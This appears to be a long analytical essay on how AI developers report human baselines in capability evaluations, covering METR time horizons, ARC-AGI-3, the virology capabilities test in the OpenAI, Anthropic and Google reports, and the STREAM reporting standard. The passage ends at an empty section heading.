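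Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but that she didn't take the figure literally. There were few long tasks, and their human times were more often "guesstimated" than those of shorter tasks. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

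Reused figures also become hard to compare when the tasks are updated. In January METR revised the human time estimates for 26 existing tasks, among other changes. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR attributed the differences mainly to the new task set and random noise, and less to new testing software. A report that quotes GPT-5's "over two hours" from the old set beside a newer model's result from the new set mixes two baselines, much like a developer that cites LAB-Bench's human scores for LABBench2.

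METR replaced part of this system in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that models usually match or beat the scores of the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. That comparison requires people who attempted the tasks, whereas the horizons can include estimated times. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the old ones, and the update's appendix covers both difficulty estimation and human baselines. The 27-hour figure is best read as combining estimated and measured human times unless METR's task data show otherwise.

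The same update compared models with people on work that is harder to score. Models did worse than humans at rating philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to judge, and according to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. That result would be a better comparison with people if it came with the share of human proposals that the same staff consider useful, because researchers also reject many of each other's ideas.

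When a report gives human hours without the number of people or a range of completion times, it is safest to assume that nobody was timed and that the hours are an estimate. Estimated hours can still give a rough sense of scale, particularly if the report includes the experts' field and what they were asked to assume, such as whether the person doing the task already knows the system.

### One task, several human times

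In an invented example, a security task first appears in a competition with 1,000 teams, and the fastest team solves it in 40 minutes. An evaluator then pays ten professionals to try it alone, with a limit of eight hours. Six succeed, in 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 hours, and four run out of time. An expert who had read the task beforehand guessed that it would take 12 hours. A model solves it in 90 minutes.

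| Human figure | Time | The model's 90 minutes | Claim it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest team | 40 minutes | More than twice as slow | The model is slower than the best competitors |
| Median of the six who succeeded | 4.5 hours | Three times as fast | The model is faster than a typical professional who can do the task |
| Median of all ten | 6.5 hours | More than four times as fast | The model is faster than a typical professional |
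| Expert's estimate | 12 hours | Eight times as fast | The model is faster than an expert expected a person to be |

The 6.5-hour figure is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth fastest times. It doesn't depend on how long the four people who failed would have needed, as long as it was more than eight hours. METR's method, which takes the geometric mean of the successful times, would give about 4.1 hours.

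If a developer treats the ability to complete an eight-hour cyber task as a warning sign, this model meets that threshold only under the expert's time estimate. Only the competition record is relevant to whether the model has overtaken top human hackers, and the model has not, at least on speed. Even that comparison favors the humans if the model is supposed to replace one person, because a team of five that worked together for the full 40 minutes used 3 hours and 20 minutes of labor.

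The sentence "the model solved a task that takes humans 40 minutes" would badly misrepresent this evidence. It presents the best performance among 1,000 teams as typical of people in general, and it makes a task that four of ten professionals failed sound easy.

### The levels behind the 96% figure

ARC-AGI-3 measures people and models in actions instead of hours. Its puzzles are small games with several levels and no instructions, and a player who finishes a level in fewer actions is more efficient. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, as saying that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), a trade magazine report, gives the figure as 96% "of the levels it completed".

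ARC Prize's own account supports both versions. The text of *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the figure as 96.0% of levels, without qualification, but the chart's caption describes each dot as a level that Astra completed. The text doesn't make clear whether ARC Prize counted unfinished levels as losses or left them out. If Astra finished 99% of the levels and the 96% applies only to those, it beat the baseline on about 95% of all levels. If it finished 90%, the figure would be about 86%. The run's overall score was 98.6%, so Astra probably completed nearly every level and the ambiguity makes little difference here, though it would make a large difference for a model that finished half the levels.

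A more important omitted condition is the supporting software, since ARC Prize ran Astra with two versions. The standard version, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. At the highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard version and 98.6% with the other, and the 96% comes from the latter. OpenAI says in a footnote to its announcement that its software changes two settings to better match real-world performance, but the quotation about human parity has no such note. The announcement's 99.9% score comes from a different run at a lower effort setting, so the two headline numbers don't describe the same performance.

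The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is unusually well documented. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute test sessions in San Francisco with 458 members of the public. Participants had one attempt at each game they played and had never seen it before. Roughly ten people tried each game. Participants received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. The later article on Astra gives the base payment as $115 and rounds the number of people to 500.

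ARC Prize has also changed which of those people it compares models with. The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. In April 2026 ARC Prize replaced this with the median player on each level, because a single lucky run could set an unreasonably strict standard. The foundation found that this and another scoring change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but models at the time scored close to zero. The switch to the median should matter most for a model that plays about as efficiently as people do. Astra's 96% is measured against the easier, median baseline.

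That median covers only players who completed the level, so the human side of the comparison should also say "completed". ARC Prize emphasizes that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. For the 25 public games, its published table lists 342 attempts and 145 full solutions, a success rate of 42%. In one game, only two of the 12 players finished the last level, so the "median human" there is the midpoint of those two players' results. Leaving out everyone who got stuck makes the baseline harder to beat, so the claim of human parity probably understates how far Astra, in that setup, was ahead of an ordinary person trying the games for the first time.

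## One virology test in three developers' reports, spring 2025

OpenAI published VCT results in its o3 report on April 16, 2025, Anthropic in its Claude Opus 4 report on May 22, and Google DeepMind in its Gemini 2.5 Pro report on June 27. OpenAI compared its models with a human average of 40%, Anthropic used 22.1%, and Google gave no human score. Reed and colleagues examined all three reports in an October 2025 study of how developers document chemical and biological benchmarks.

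### How the study graded the reports

The researchers checked every such benchmark in the three reports against STREAM, the proposed reporting standard. They rated whether the developer's description met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Partial credit required all the minimum details in STREAM's rubric, and full credit also required all or most of the extra details.

Two researchers independently rated most of the tests and wrote down their reasons, but for lack of time only one did the first round for Gemini. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, using a majority vote in the few cases where they couldn't agree. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the ratings. Reed and colleagues released a spreadsheet with the paper that gives the rating and reasoning for each criterion. The criterion numbers in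 the paper's text do not always match those in its checklist, so it is safer to look up the ratings for human baselines by the wording of the criteria.

STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives for different kinds of test, which is probably why the paper's totals use 23. For 16 of the 23, at least one developer earned partial credit or better on at least one test, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. No developer earned any credit on the other seven, which include printing a sample question and specifying what results would have changed the developer's conclusions.

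The figure of 16 combines the best practice found across all the tests, and no single test came close to it. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, for LAB-Bench, and Google's was 5 of 19, for both the VCT and WMDP.

These counts are a poor guide to the quality of a human baseline, because a missing sample question counts as much as a missing human score. LAB-Bench is Anthropic's best-documented test by this measure. In its section on the test, Anthropic describes the human baselines as "clear reference points" but does not mention FutureHouse's warning that the human score on Cloning Scenarios may be unreasonably low. Cloning Scenarios is one of the three categories where Anthropic reports that Opus 4 matched or beat people.

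The study is also limited to one report per company, from one season, and to chemical and biological benchmarks, so it can't show how developers document human times on cyber tasks. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. When Ho and Berg looked at eight companies in June 2025, they found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk, so a broader sample would probably have scored worse.

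All three researchers had also helped write STREAM, which came out after the reports they graded with it, so the companies could not have used it as a checklist. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with both the criteria and their ratings. The companies' statements about the VCT don't depend on those judgments, and anyone can check them in the reports.

### Two human scores for one test

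OpenAI and Google both used an early variant of the VCT with a slightly different set of questions. In the o3 report, OpenAI (2025) describes 350 virology questions from SecureBio, whereas the final VCT has 322. OpenAI used the single-select format and reported that all its models, even the older GPT-4o, scored above "the average human baseline (40%)". It did not explain who the human participants were, how many there were, who tested them or under what conditions.

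OpenAI had already made this comparison in its *Deep research system card*, about an earlier model that browses the web. The card describes the same number of SecureBio questions in the same format and makes the same claim about the human average, but doesn't give the figure in the text. The best version of the earlier model scored 62%, which OpenAI called an uplift of 21% over GPT-4o. If that means percentage points, GPT-4o scored about 41%, one point above the human average of 40%. A lead that small could easily disappear with a different group of experts, and OpenAI didn't give readers a way to judge how precise the 40% was.

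Anthropic said in the Opus 4 report that it used the harder "multiple select" variant, its name for the multiple-response format. It credited the 22.1% to SecureBio's paper and considered its threshold reached if a model matched or exceeded that score. This was the only one of the three reports in which the human and model scores demonstrably came from the same format.

Even so, Anthropic didn't report how many experts took the test, what their time limit was, or that they answered questions from their own specialties. It also used "10-shot prompting", which normally means showing the model ten worked examples before each question. SecureBio's account of the human test doesn't mention giving the virologists any examples. In its chart caption, Anthropic calls the test "VMQA/VCT", which combines the early variant's name with the final one, so readers might wonder which set of questions the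 model answered.

Anthropic considered the test saturated because even its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten the human baseline. Three weeks later, Ho and Berg called the VCT the only one of the three most common public benchmarks that was not saturated. Anthropic meant that the test could no longer show that its models were below expert level, while Ho and Berg meant that models still had plenty of room to improve on it. Both were right, since the best score SecureBio had published was 43.8%.

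Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), from May 9, calls the test "VMQA single-choice" and explains in a footnote that this was an earlier version of the VCT. Google shuffled the answer options over 100 runs and averaged the results, so that a model couldn't gain from favoring, say, the first option. It compared the scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues graded Google's June report and found labeled confidence intervals for the VCT, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had provided, but still no human score. Readers could therefore see that the new model scored higher than its predecessors, but not whether any of them was near a virologist's level.

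| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Early variant, 350 questions | Number not given | Early variant, number not given |
| Format | Single-select | Multiple-response | Single-select |
| Human score | 40%, no source given | 22.1%, credited to SecureBio | None |
| Labeled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |

According to Anthropic, major developers share this test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. They could presumably have agreed there on one format and one human score.

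Reed and colleagues suggest that developers could easily fill some gaps by summarizing details from a benchmark's original paper, such as the human results. Following that advice would have made Google's report worse, because the benchmark paper's human score came from a different format and a slightly different set of questions than Google used. Google cited the paper and may have left the score out for this reason. If so, it should have told readers, because the unexplained omission looks like an oversight.

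### What 22.1% means in each format

If every question has five options, a blind guess is right 20% of the time in the single-select format. In the multiple-response format, only one of the 2⁵ = 32 possible answers earns credit, so a blind guess is right about 3% of the time. A score of 22.1% is barely above the guessing rate in the first format and about seven times the guessing rate in the second.

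A simple model makes the difference clearer. If a person knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance g of guessing right, the expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)g, and therefore k = (s − g)/(1 − g).

A score of 22.1% in the multiple-response format gives a k of 19.6%, so the person knows about one answer in five. In the single-select format, the same score gives a k of 2.6%, or about one answer in forty.

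By the same formula, experts who know 19.6% of the answers would score about 36% in the single-select format. Real experts would probably do better, because they can often rule out some options before guessing. OpenAI's 40% is therefore about what virologists of similar ability would be expected to score on the easier version, but OpenAI did not confirm that the figure came from such a test.

The difference in questions is too small to explain the gap between 22.1% and 40%. If the early set consisted of the final 322 questions plus 28 others, and the experts had answered all 28 correctly, their average would have risen only to about 28%. Either the format or the people must account for most of the gap.

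With two model scores and two human scores available for o3, someone could publish any of four comparisons:

| | Humans at 22.1% (multiple-response) | Humans at 40% (OpenAI's figure) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 at 59% (single-select) | Model leads by 37 points | Model leads by 19 points |
| o3 at 44% (multiple-response) | Model leads by 22 points | Model leads by 4 points |

If the 40% is a single-select score, the two like-for-like comparisons roughly agree, with leads of 19 and 22 points. The mismatched comparisons range from near parity to a lead of 37 points. A mismatch can also reverse the result for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, which scored 35% in the multiple-response format. That is 13 points above the virologists' 22.1% but five points below the 40%.

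Reed and colleagues' chart for Gemini has the same kind of mismatch as the top left cell. They concluded from it that Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. Assuming the virology test is one of the three, the expert bar is probably at least 14 points too low for the format Gemini took. The broad conclusion still holds, because SecureBio tested Gemini in the experts' format and found that it beat most of them. But the chart is not good evidence of how large the lead was.

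Reed and colleagues write that the OpenAI and Anthropic reports both included the human baseline, but their text doesn't mention that the two reports gave different numbers. The numbers can also confuse someone who follows only one company. The human score on what looks like the same test fell by almost half between OpenAI's o3 report and its 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, which used 22.1%.

### What the format did to o3 and o1

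OpenAI reported that o3 and o1 both scored 59% on the single-select version of the virology test. SecureBio later tested the two models in the multiple-response format, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier single-select format may have been too saturated to show the improvement.

This is possible, but 59% would be a strangely low ceiling, because it would mean that about four in ten questions were faulty or could not be answered reliably in that format. Chance is another explanation. With 350 questions and scores near 59%, the difference between two models has a margin of error of roughly seven points, and SecureBio's nine-point gap has a similar one. Both margins are probably somewhat smaller, because the two models being compared answered the same questions. Both results are compatible with a true gap of four or five points. OpenAI and SecureBio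 also used different sets of questions and may have prompted the models differently, so format was not the only difference between their tests.

The harder, multiple-response format tends to spread out models' scores. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 81% of the time, independently, will get 35% of the questions fully right. At 85% per statement, it will get 44%. o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, so an improvement of four points per statement would be enough to produce the nine-point gap. This makes the format better at detecting progress, but it also means a large difference in scores can reflect a modest difference in knowledge.

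These results also show why nobody should convert scores between formats with a formula and publish the result as a measurement. The guessing formula implies that a model scoring 59% in the single-select format answers 49% of the questions correctly without guessing, and should score about 50% in the multiple-response format. Both models scored lower than that. The single-select format had presumably given them credit for partial knowledge, which is enough to pick the best of five options but not to judge all five correctly. The same is likely true of people. A developer that wants to use SecureBio's human score has to run the multiple-response version, as Anthropic did.

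OpenAI disclosed that it used the single-select format, and it could not yet have compared this with SecureBio's recommended method. But it could have said where the 40% came from and whether the people answered in the same format as the models.

### How OpenAI changed ProtocolQA

OpenAI documented another test in the same report much better. For its version of ProtocolQA, OpenAI removed the options from 108 of FutureHouse's multiple-choice questions. The test-taker learns what happened when someone followed a faulty procedure and must explain how to fix it in a short answer. OpenAI said this made the test harder and more realistic. Reed and colleagues single out OpenAI's description as a clear explanation of a changed method.

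FutureHouse's human scores no longer applied, so OpenAI used its own baseline. It came from 19 PhD scientists, each with more than a year of laboratory experience, who had taken the open-ended version. Their consensus score was 54% and their median score was 42%.

This baseline also predates April 2025. In the deep research card, OpenAI describes "new expert baselining" with 19 PhD scientists on the same 108 questions. The o3 report repeats the description almost word for word but drops "new", so a reader could easily assume that OpenAI had tested people for the o3 launch. Reusing the scores did not harm the comparison, because the questions and format had stayed the same, but a reference to the earlier card would have made the reuse clear.

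All the o3 and o4-mini models that OpenAI tested scored below the consensus, and only one beat the median expert. It was a version of o3 that could browse the internet and that OpenAI had trained to answer even unsafe requests. OpenAI did not report whether the 19 scientists could go online. If they couldn't, that model had help the experts lacked, which could matter a great deal on ProtocolQA because the correct procedures are public.

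The report also doesn't specify how long the scientists had, or whether each of them answered all 108 questions. The 54% figure is harder to interpret. The 19 scientists wrote their own answers, so finding a consensus required deciding which answers amounted to the same fix, and OpenAI did not explain how it did this.

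## The 2025 proposal that reports restate outside baselines in full

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard. To meet it, OpenAI would have had to report how long its 19 scientists had and what they could look up. STREAM's eight authors include staff of METR and SecureBio, both of which produce human baselines that other groups cite. Another 23 experts, some of them at AI companies, commented on drafts. Version 1 covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, but its authors think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

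### What a report has to include

Three of STREAM's criteria apply to a report that uses a human baseline. A report earns half a point for partial credit on a criterion and one point for full credit.

| Criterion | Minimum | Extra details for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 5(i-a), the people | Number of participants; experts' fields and their education or professional experience; for non-experts, what kind of people they were | How the evaluators recruited them; anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing everyone from one research group |
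| 5(i-b), the scores | A suitable summary statistic, such as the mean | A confidence interval or similar; clear labels; a reason for the choice of statistic; important differences from the model's test |
| 5(i-c), the conditions | Time allowed; resources such as internet access | Incentives; time people actually spent; any other conditions or problems that may have affected scores |

Under this scheme, a report that gives only the experts' average score gets half a point out of three. A report without a human baseline is scored on two other criteria, and gets two points out of two if it gives a good reason for the omission and a good alternative reference point. A developer that can't find out where its human score came from would probably do better to drop the score and explain why.

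The body of the standard requires every report to give the reason for its choice of statistic (5(i-b)). The scoring rubric at the end requires this only when the human statistic is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's. Under either version, OpenAI would have to explain why it compares its models with the 80th-percentile expert.

Criterion 5(i-b) also covers differences between the people's test and the model's, for example if experts answered only questions from their own specialties. This information keeps readers from comparing a single-select model score with a multiple-response human score. But McCaslin and colleagues made it an extra detail, required only "where applicable", and they concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored such an item. A report could print the virologists' 22.1% beside a single-select score without comment and still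 get half a point for the human statistic. Another criterion requires the report to give the model's answer format, but readers could spot the mismatch only if they already knew which format the virologists had.

The standard includes a sample answer for each criterion, about an invented study of 15 experts. The answers give the experts' fields and years of experience, their locations (13 of the 15 are based in the US), their pay of $200 an hour with bonuses for high scores, and the extra hour given to one person who had technical trouble. The experts' average is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Because 70% falls within that interval, a model with that score has not clearly beaten the experts, though a reader who saw only the average would assume it had.

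### Why a reference to another document doesn't count

Each of the three criteria ends with the same rule that all the information must be in the model report, "even if the baselining was done externally or was detailed elsewhere". The first half of that clause covers third-party baselines such as SecureBio's. The second half covers reused baselines that a developer described in an earlier report, so Anthropic would not earn credit for details by referring to its previous system cards.

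The rule follows from a broader decision to grade each report as a single document. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a developer that leaves a benchmark paper's human scores out of its own report. That report fails the baseline criteria, however thorough the paper is. They want outside readers to find all the evidence in one place and not miss anything important.

The proposal is less strict about some other details. A developer that runs its tests with open-source agent software only has to name the software. If it uses a public benchmark unchanged, it can get partial credit for describing the answer key just by naming the benchmark and its designers' institution. This difference is defensible because anyone can download the software and see what it does, but nobody can rerun a test of 36 virologists to find out how much time they had.

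The three criteria do not require a report to say who measured the human score or when, which leaves a gap for borrowed baselines. The standard's fill-in template has no space for these facts either. A separate criterion requires the affiliation of the test's designers, which often reveals who ran the baseline too, but it would not for OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, because FutureHouse wrote the original questions and OpenAI used its own baseline. A developer could therefore get full marks on all three criteria with a two-year-old baseline, while readers assumed that it had just tested people for the new model. Naming the source and the year would prevent this.

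### What the original studies leave out

A developer can't restate details that the original study left out, and these studies often omit basic ones. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines using a checklist based on how psychologists, economists and political scientists measure differences between groups of people. In a summary for general readers, they conclude that most comparisons between people and AI "aren't very trustworthy". Many studies tested too few people, or gave people and AI systems tasks that looked the same but differed.

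The review's findings mean that a strict rule about restating will often expose gaps in the original study, not just in the developer's report. For example, FutureHouse's announcement of LAB-Bench gives neither the number of biologists nor their time limit, so a developer that relied on it could not reach the minimum for 5(i-a) or 5(i-c) without asking FutureHouse. The review assesses only the original studies, so it doesn't measure how much more detail is lost when a developer borrows a score.

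One benefit of the rule is that it makes writers ask about missing details. A writer who has to describe the time limit in a sentence will notice at once if it is missing, but may never notice when typing only "expert baseline: 22.1%" and a citation. The groups that measure baselines could make this easier by publishing a short description for others to copy. McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest that evaluators hired by a company fill in the parts of the report they know best.

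### Would a citation be enough?

The alternative is to print the human score, cite its source and let readers look up the rest. The argument for this below is a reconstruction, not any developer's stated position.

Researchers routinely cite a published method instead of describing it again. A reader who doubts the 22.1% can consult SecureBio's paper, which will be more complete than a developer's summary. Some model reports already run to hundreds of pages, and developers write them on tight commercial schedules. Describing the human participants for every test would make the important findings harder to find. Developers could also make mistakes each time they restate a baseline, and some details of tests related to biological weapons may be too sensitive to publish.

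The worry about mistakes has real evidence behind it. If OpenAI's 2026 card had simply referred readers to the 2025 one for the ProtocolQA baseline, it could not have relabeled the 54% from a "consensus" to an "80th-percentile" score. Errors can also accumulate when each report copies from the one before. Suppose that a fact has a 1% chance of becoming garbled each time someone copies it. After ten reports in a chain, the chance that it is wrong is

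1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If all ten reports copy from the original study, the chance of an error is 1% in each. This is a good reason to go back to the original and cite it beside the restated facts, so that readers can check them. A shared database of human baselines would also be a better source for developers than each other's reports. It could work like the one *Evaluation Cards* has for AI test results, in which anyone can flag a wrong number by supplying a source, and corrections are versioned.

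The objection about length is weaker. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own specimen answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. The three baseline specimens come to about 300 words, and they are deliberately thorough. Ten tests described at that length would add perhaps six pages to a report. A description of the VCT baseline could be much shorter:

> SecureBio tested 36 virologists on multiple-response questions from their own specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, but not language models or colleagues. They averaged 22.1%. Our model answered every question in the same format.

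That is 42 words, and adding the virologists' education or experience would bring it to the minimum for all three criteria. Finding the facts would take longer than writing them down, since a careful developer would ask SecureBio for the test's exact time limit. But a developer that uses the score in decisions about safeguards should know these facts anyway.

A long report can also put the main findings first and describe the participants in an appendix. The UK AI Security Institute advises evaluators to make the key elements of a report understandable to non-specialists without losing technical detail.

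Citing a public source works only if there is one, and OpenAI gave none for the 40% human average in its o3 report. Other sources change after a developer has used them, as ARC Prize's and METR's human figures did, so a link to a live web page may lead to a different figure from the one in the report. Developers can avoid this by citing a dated version.

A permanent, public source can still be the wrong one for the test the developer ran. Reed and colleagues found an early variant of the VCT in OpenAI's and Google's reports, and the final VCT paper was the wrong source for that variant. SecureBio could not have warned readers of this in its paper, because only the developer could say how its test differed.

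A citation is not enough because readers can learn from a good source who the experts were and how long they had, but not how the developer compared its model with them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report comes close to the ideal case for a citation, since it credited a public paper and used the same format as the virologists. Readers still needed Anthropic to disclose that it had used 10-shot prompting.

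Facts about a human baseline are rarely sensitive enough to withhold. Knowing that 36 people had half an hour per question, for example, wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. There may be exceptions, such as a group of specialists so small that their fields and career histories would identify them, or a breakdown of scores that reveals which steps experts find hardest. In these cases, McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit the details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and confirms this in its report. The independent party must also vouch for what it saw. Readers then know that somebody competent has checked the baseline, though they still can't judge whether the human conditions matched the model's.

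### Leaving the human score out

STREAM lets developers omit a human score if testing people would be infeasible, because of the cost, the law or safety risks, or if the result would no longer be informative. McCaslin and colleagues consider a comparison uninformative if the tasks are trivially easy for people, or if less capable models have already scored far above experts. The developer has to give its reason and, for full credit, support it with evidence such as earlier test results or a cost estimate.

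The report also has to give readers another way to interpret the model's score, such as the scores of earlier models or a threshold set by a panel of experts. In the sample answer, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds of discussion that a score of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and that a higher score would be highly concerning. To get full credit, the developer must explain why its reference point is valid and what the main uncertainties are.

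Many biology tests probably now qualify for the exemption. Under STREAM, a developer that considers the VCT saturated, as Anthropic did in May 2025, could replace the 22.1% expert baseline with a sentence explaining that models outscored the experts long ago.

That sentence would still depend on the old baseline. Suppose that biologists scored 30% on a test because they skipped half the questions, and would have scored 60% if they had answered them all. An earlier model that scored 45% would appear to beat the experts by 15 points, when it was actually 15 points below what they could have scored. If the developer then drops the human score as uninformative, it removes the one number that might have led someone to look into the problem. LAB-Bench's Cloning Scenarios carry this risk because models have surpassed a doubtful human score there. Before dropping a human baseline, a developer should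 describe it fully one last time, or at least cite a report that does.

### What the EU and California require

Neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish the details in STREAM's baseline criteria. The code comes closer, since companies that sign it agree, under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, to describe "how the scores compare to human baselines (where applicable)". The sentence "our model scored above the expert average of 22.1%" would seem to satisfy this, because the code has no specific rule about how many people took the test, their qualifications or their time limit. The code is much more specific about the model's results, for which companies must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also requires evaluations to be rigorous and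 reproducible, which could give regulators grounds to ask about a weak baseline. Companies may provide reports by independent evaluators as a hyperlink.

Under the code, a company puts all this in a "Model Report", which it submits to the Commission's AI Office and doesn't have to publish in full. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies publish only high-level summaries, and only when needed to reduce risks. The code is also voluntary, since companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce for these models since August 2, 2026. A company can therefore comply fully without outsiders learning where a human score came from.

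California's law, SB 53, does require public documents. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, lists their contents as a model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, third-party evaluations and safety measures, but not human baselines. The law also prohibits some false or misleading statements, but it exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer that honestly compared scores from two different formats would therefore probably not violate the law. According to the same analysis, developers send the state only confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used internally, so the public might never see a human baseline used in those assessments.

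Governments have also issued guidance on the quality of human baselines. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It recommends human baselines for comparing AI with other approaches, and adds that they "should themselves be statistically robust". It also recommends that evaluators document what they can learn about how a benchmark's makers built and validated it. STREAM, by contrast, sets no standard of quality, so a report can get full marks for a baseline of three badly chosen experts if it describes them accurately.

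## Old human scores in reports on new models, 2025 to 2026

More than a year after the VCT came out, Anthropic was still comparing new models with SecureBio's virologists. It used their average score of 0.221 as its benchmark of notable capability in the system cards for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Claude Mythos 5 (June) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September). All three models scored more than twice as high.

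### Where the references lead

In the September card, Anthropic says it has described its older virology tests "in detail in prior system cards", without naming one. The previous Mythos card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, has nearly the same sentence, as does the April card for Mythos Preview.

All three cards report that "expert baseliners" averaged 0.221. The passages on the test don't give the number of experts, their qualifications, their time limit or what they could look up. They name SecureBio as a maker of the test but don't say that it measured the human score.

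Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 at least credited SecureBio and specified the "multiple select" format, which the 2026 cards shorten to "multiple-choice". But it gave no more detail about the experts than those cards do. Anthropic published several more cards between May 2025 and April 2026, including one for Claude Opus 4.6, and any of them might describe the experts more fully. Readers would do better to start with SecureBio than to search them all.

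Anthropic promises only a detailed description of the tests, which needn't include the people who took them. For a set of AI research tasks, though, Anthropic gives a precise reference in the September card, to section 8.3 of the Opus 4.6 card, and a similar reference for the VCT would have taken a few words.

The 2026 cards also do not make entirely clear which questions the models answered. A chart caption in the April card calls the test "VMQA", the name of the early variant that OpenAI and Google had used. All three cards describe it as a set of virology questions that include images, but only 221 of the 322 questions in SecureBio's final version have an image. If Anthropic ran only those, its models took a different test from the experts, whose average SecureBio reported for the VCT as a whole. The description may just be loose, but Anthropic could clear this up by reporting the number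 of questions.

Two days after releasing the June card, Anthropic corrected it to credit the Center for AI Safety as a co-creator of the VCT and recorded the change in a changelog at the front. Anthropic could add the facts about the virologists in the same way.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), concentrating on what was new. His biology section quotes no VCT score, but it does quote a different kind of human comparison, in which graders estimated how many working days a team would have needed without the model.

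### A changed test beside an unchanged human score

In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had updated its version of the VCT so that newer models could use their "thinking and effort settings", which control how much a model reasons before it answers. It reran two older models on the updated version and printed both sets of scores. With the figures from the April and June cards, the record looks like this:

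| Model | Earlier version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.48 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.57 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.47 | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 0.58 |

Two models took both versions of the test. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by three points on the old version and trailed it by four on the updated one. Anthropic concludes that the updated test "maintains parity" with the old one and that the deviations don't reflect meaningful differences in the capabilities it is worried about.

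That is a reasonable conclusion about risk, but it means the test can't rank these models. If each score came from one pass through 322 questions, its standard error would be up to 2.8 points, and that of the change between two passes by the same model would be up to 3.9. Changes of three and four points could easily be chance. Anthropic averaged its scores over several trials, which reduces the noise, but the chart caption doesn't give the number of trials. If the changes are noise, the gaps between the latest models are noise too. If the new settings caused the changes, settings affect scores as much as moving from one model to the next does.

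Rerunning older models is still the right way to handle a changed test. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 in June, but on the updated version it scored 0.59, slightly better than Mythos 5.1's 0.58. Without the rerun, readers would have compared 0.58 with 0.56 and concluded that the new model was slightly better.

Nobody can retest the virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, the nearest thing they had to an effort setting. Anthropic doesn't state which effort level its models used on the VCT. The models led by more than 30 points, so differences in effort can't change the finding that they outscored the experts, but they could change the size of the lead, which people tend to quote.

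Anthropic also changed how it chose which model score to report. The April card gave the highest score across several snapshots of the model taken during training. The June card gave the score of one earlier snapshot that would answer even unsafe requests. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the model's true level. If three equally capable snapshots were each tested once, with a standard error of 2.8 points, the best score would on average be about 2.4 points above their true level. That is larger than the drop from Mythos Preview's 0.574 to Mythos 5's 0.56. The human score is an average over people, so the April card also compared the model's best result with a typical human one.

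In June, Anthropic made another correction, slightly revising Opus 4.8's scores after finding that errors in the model's tool use had affected the tests. The human reference stayed at 0.221 throughout, which makes the comparison look steadier than it was.

### Dyno's 57 participants

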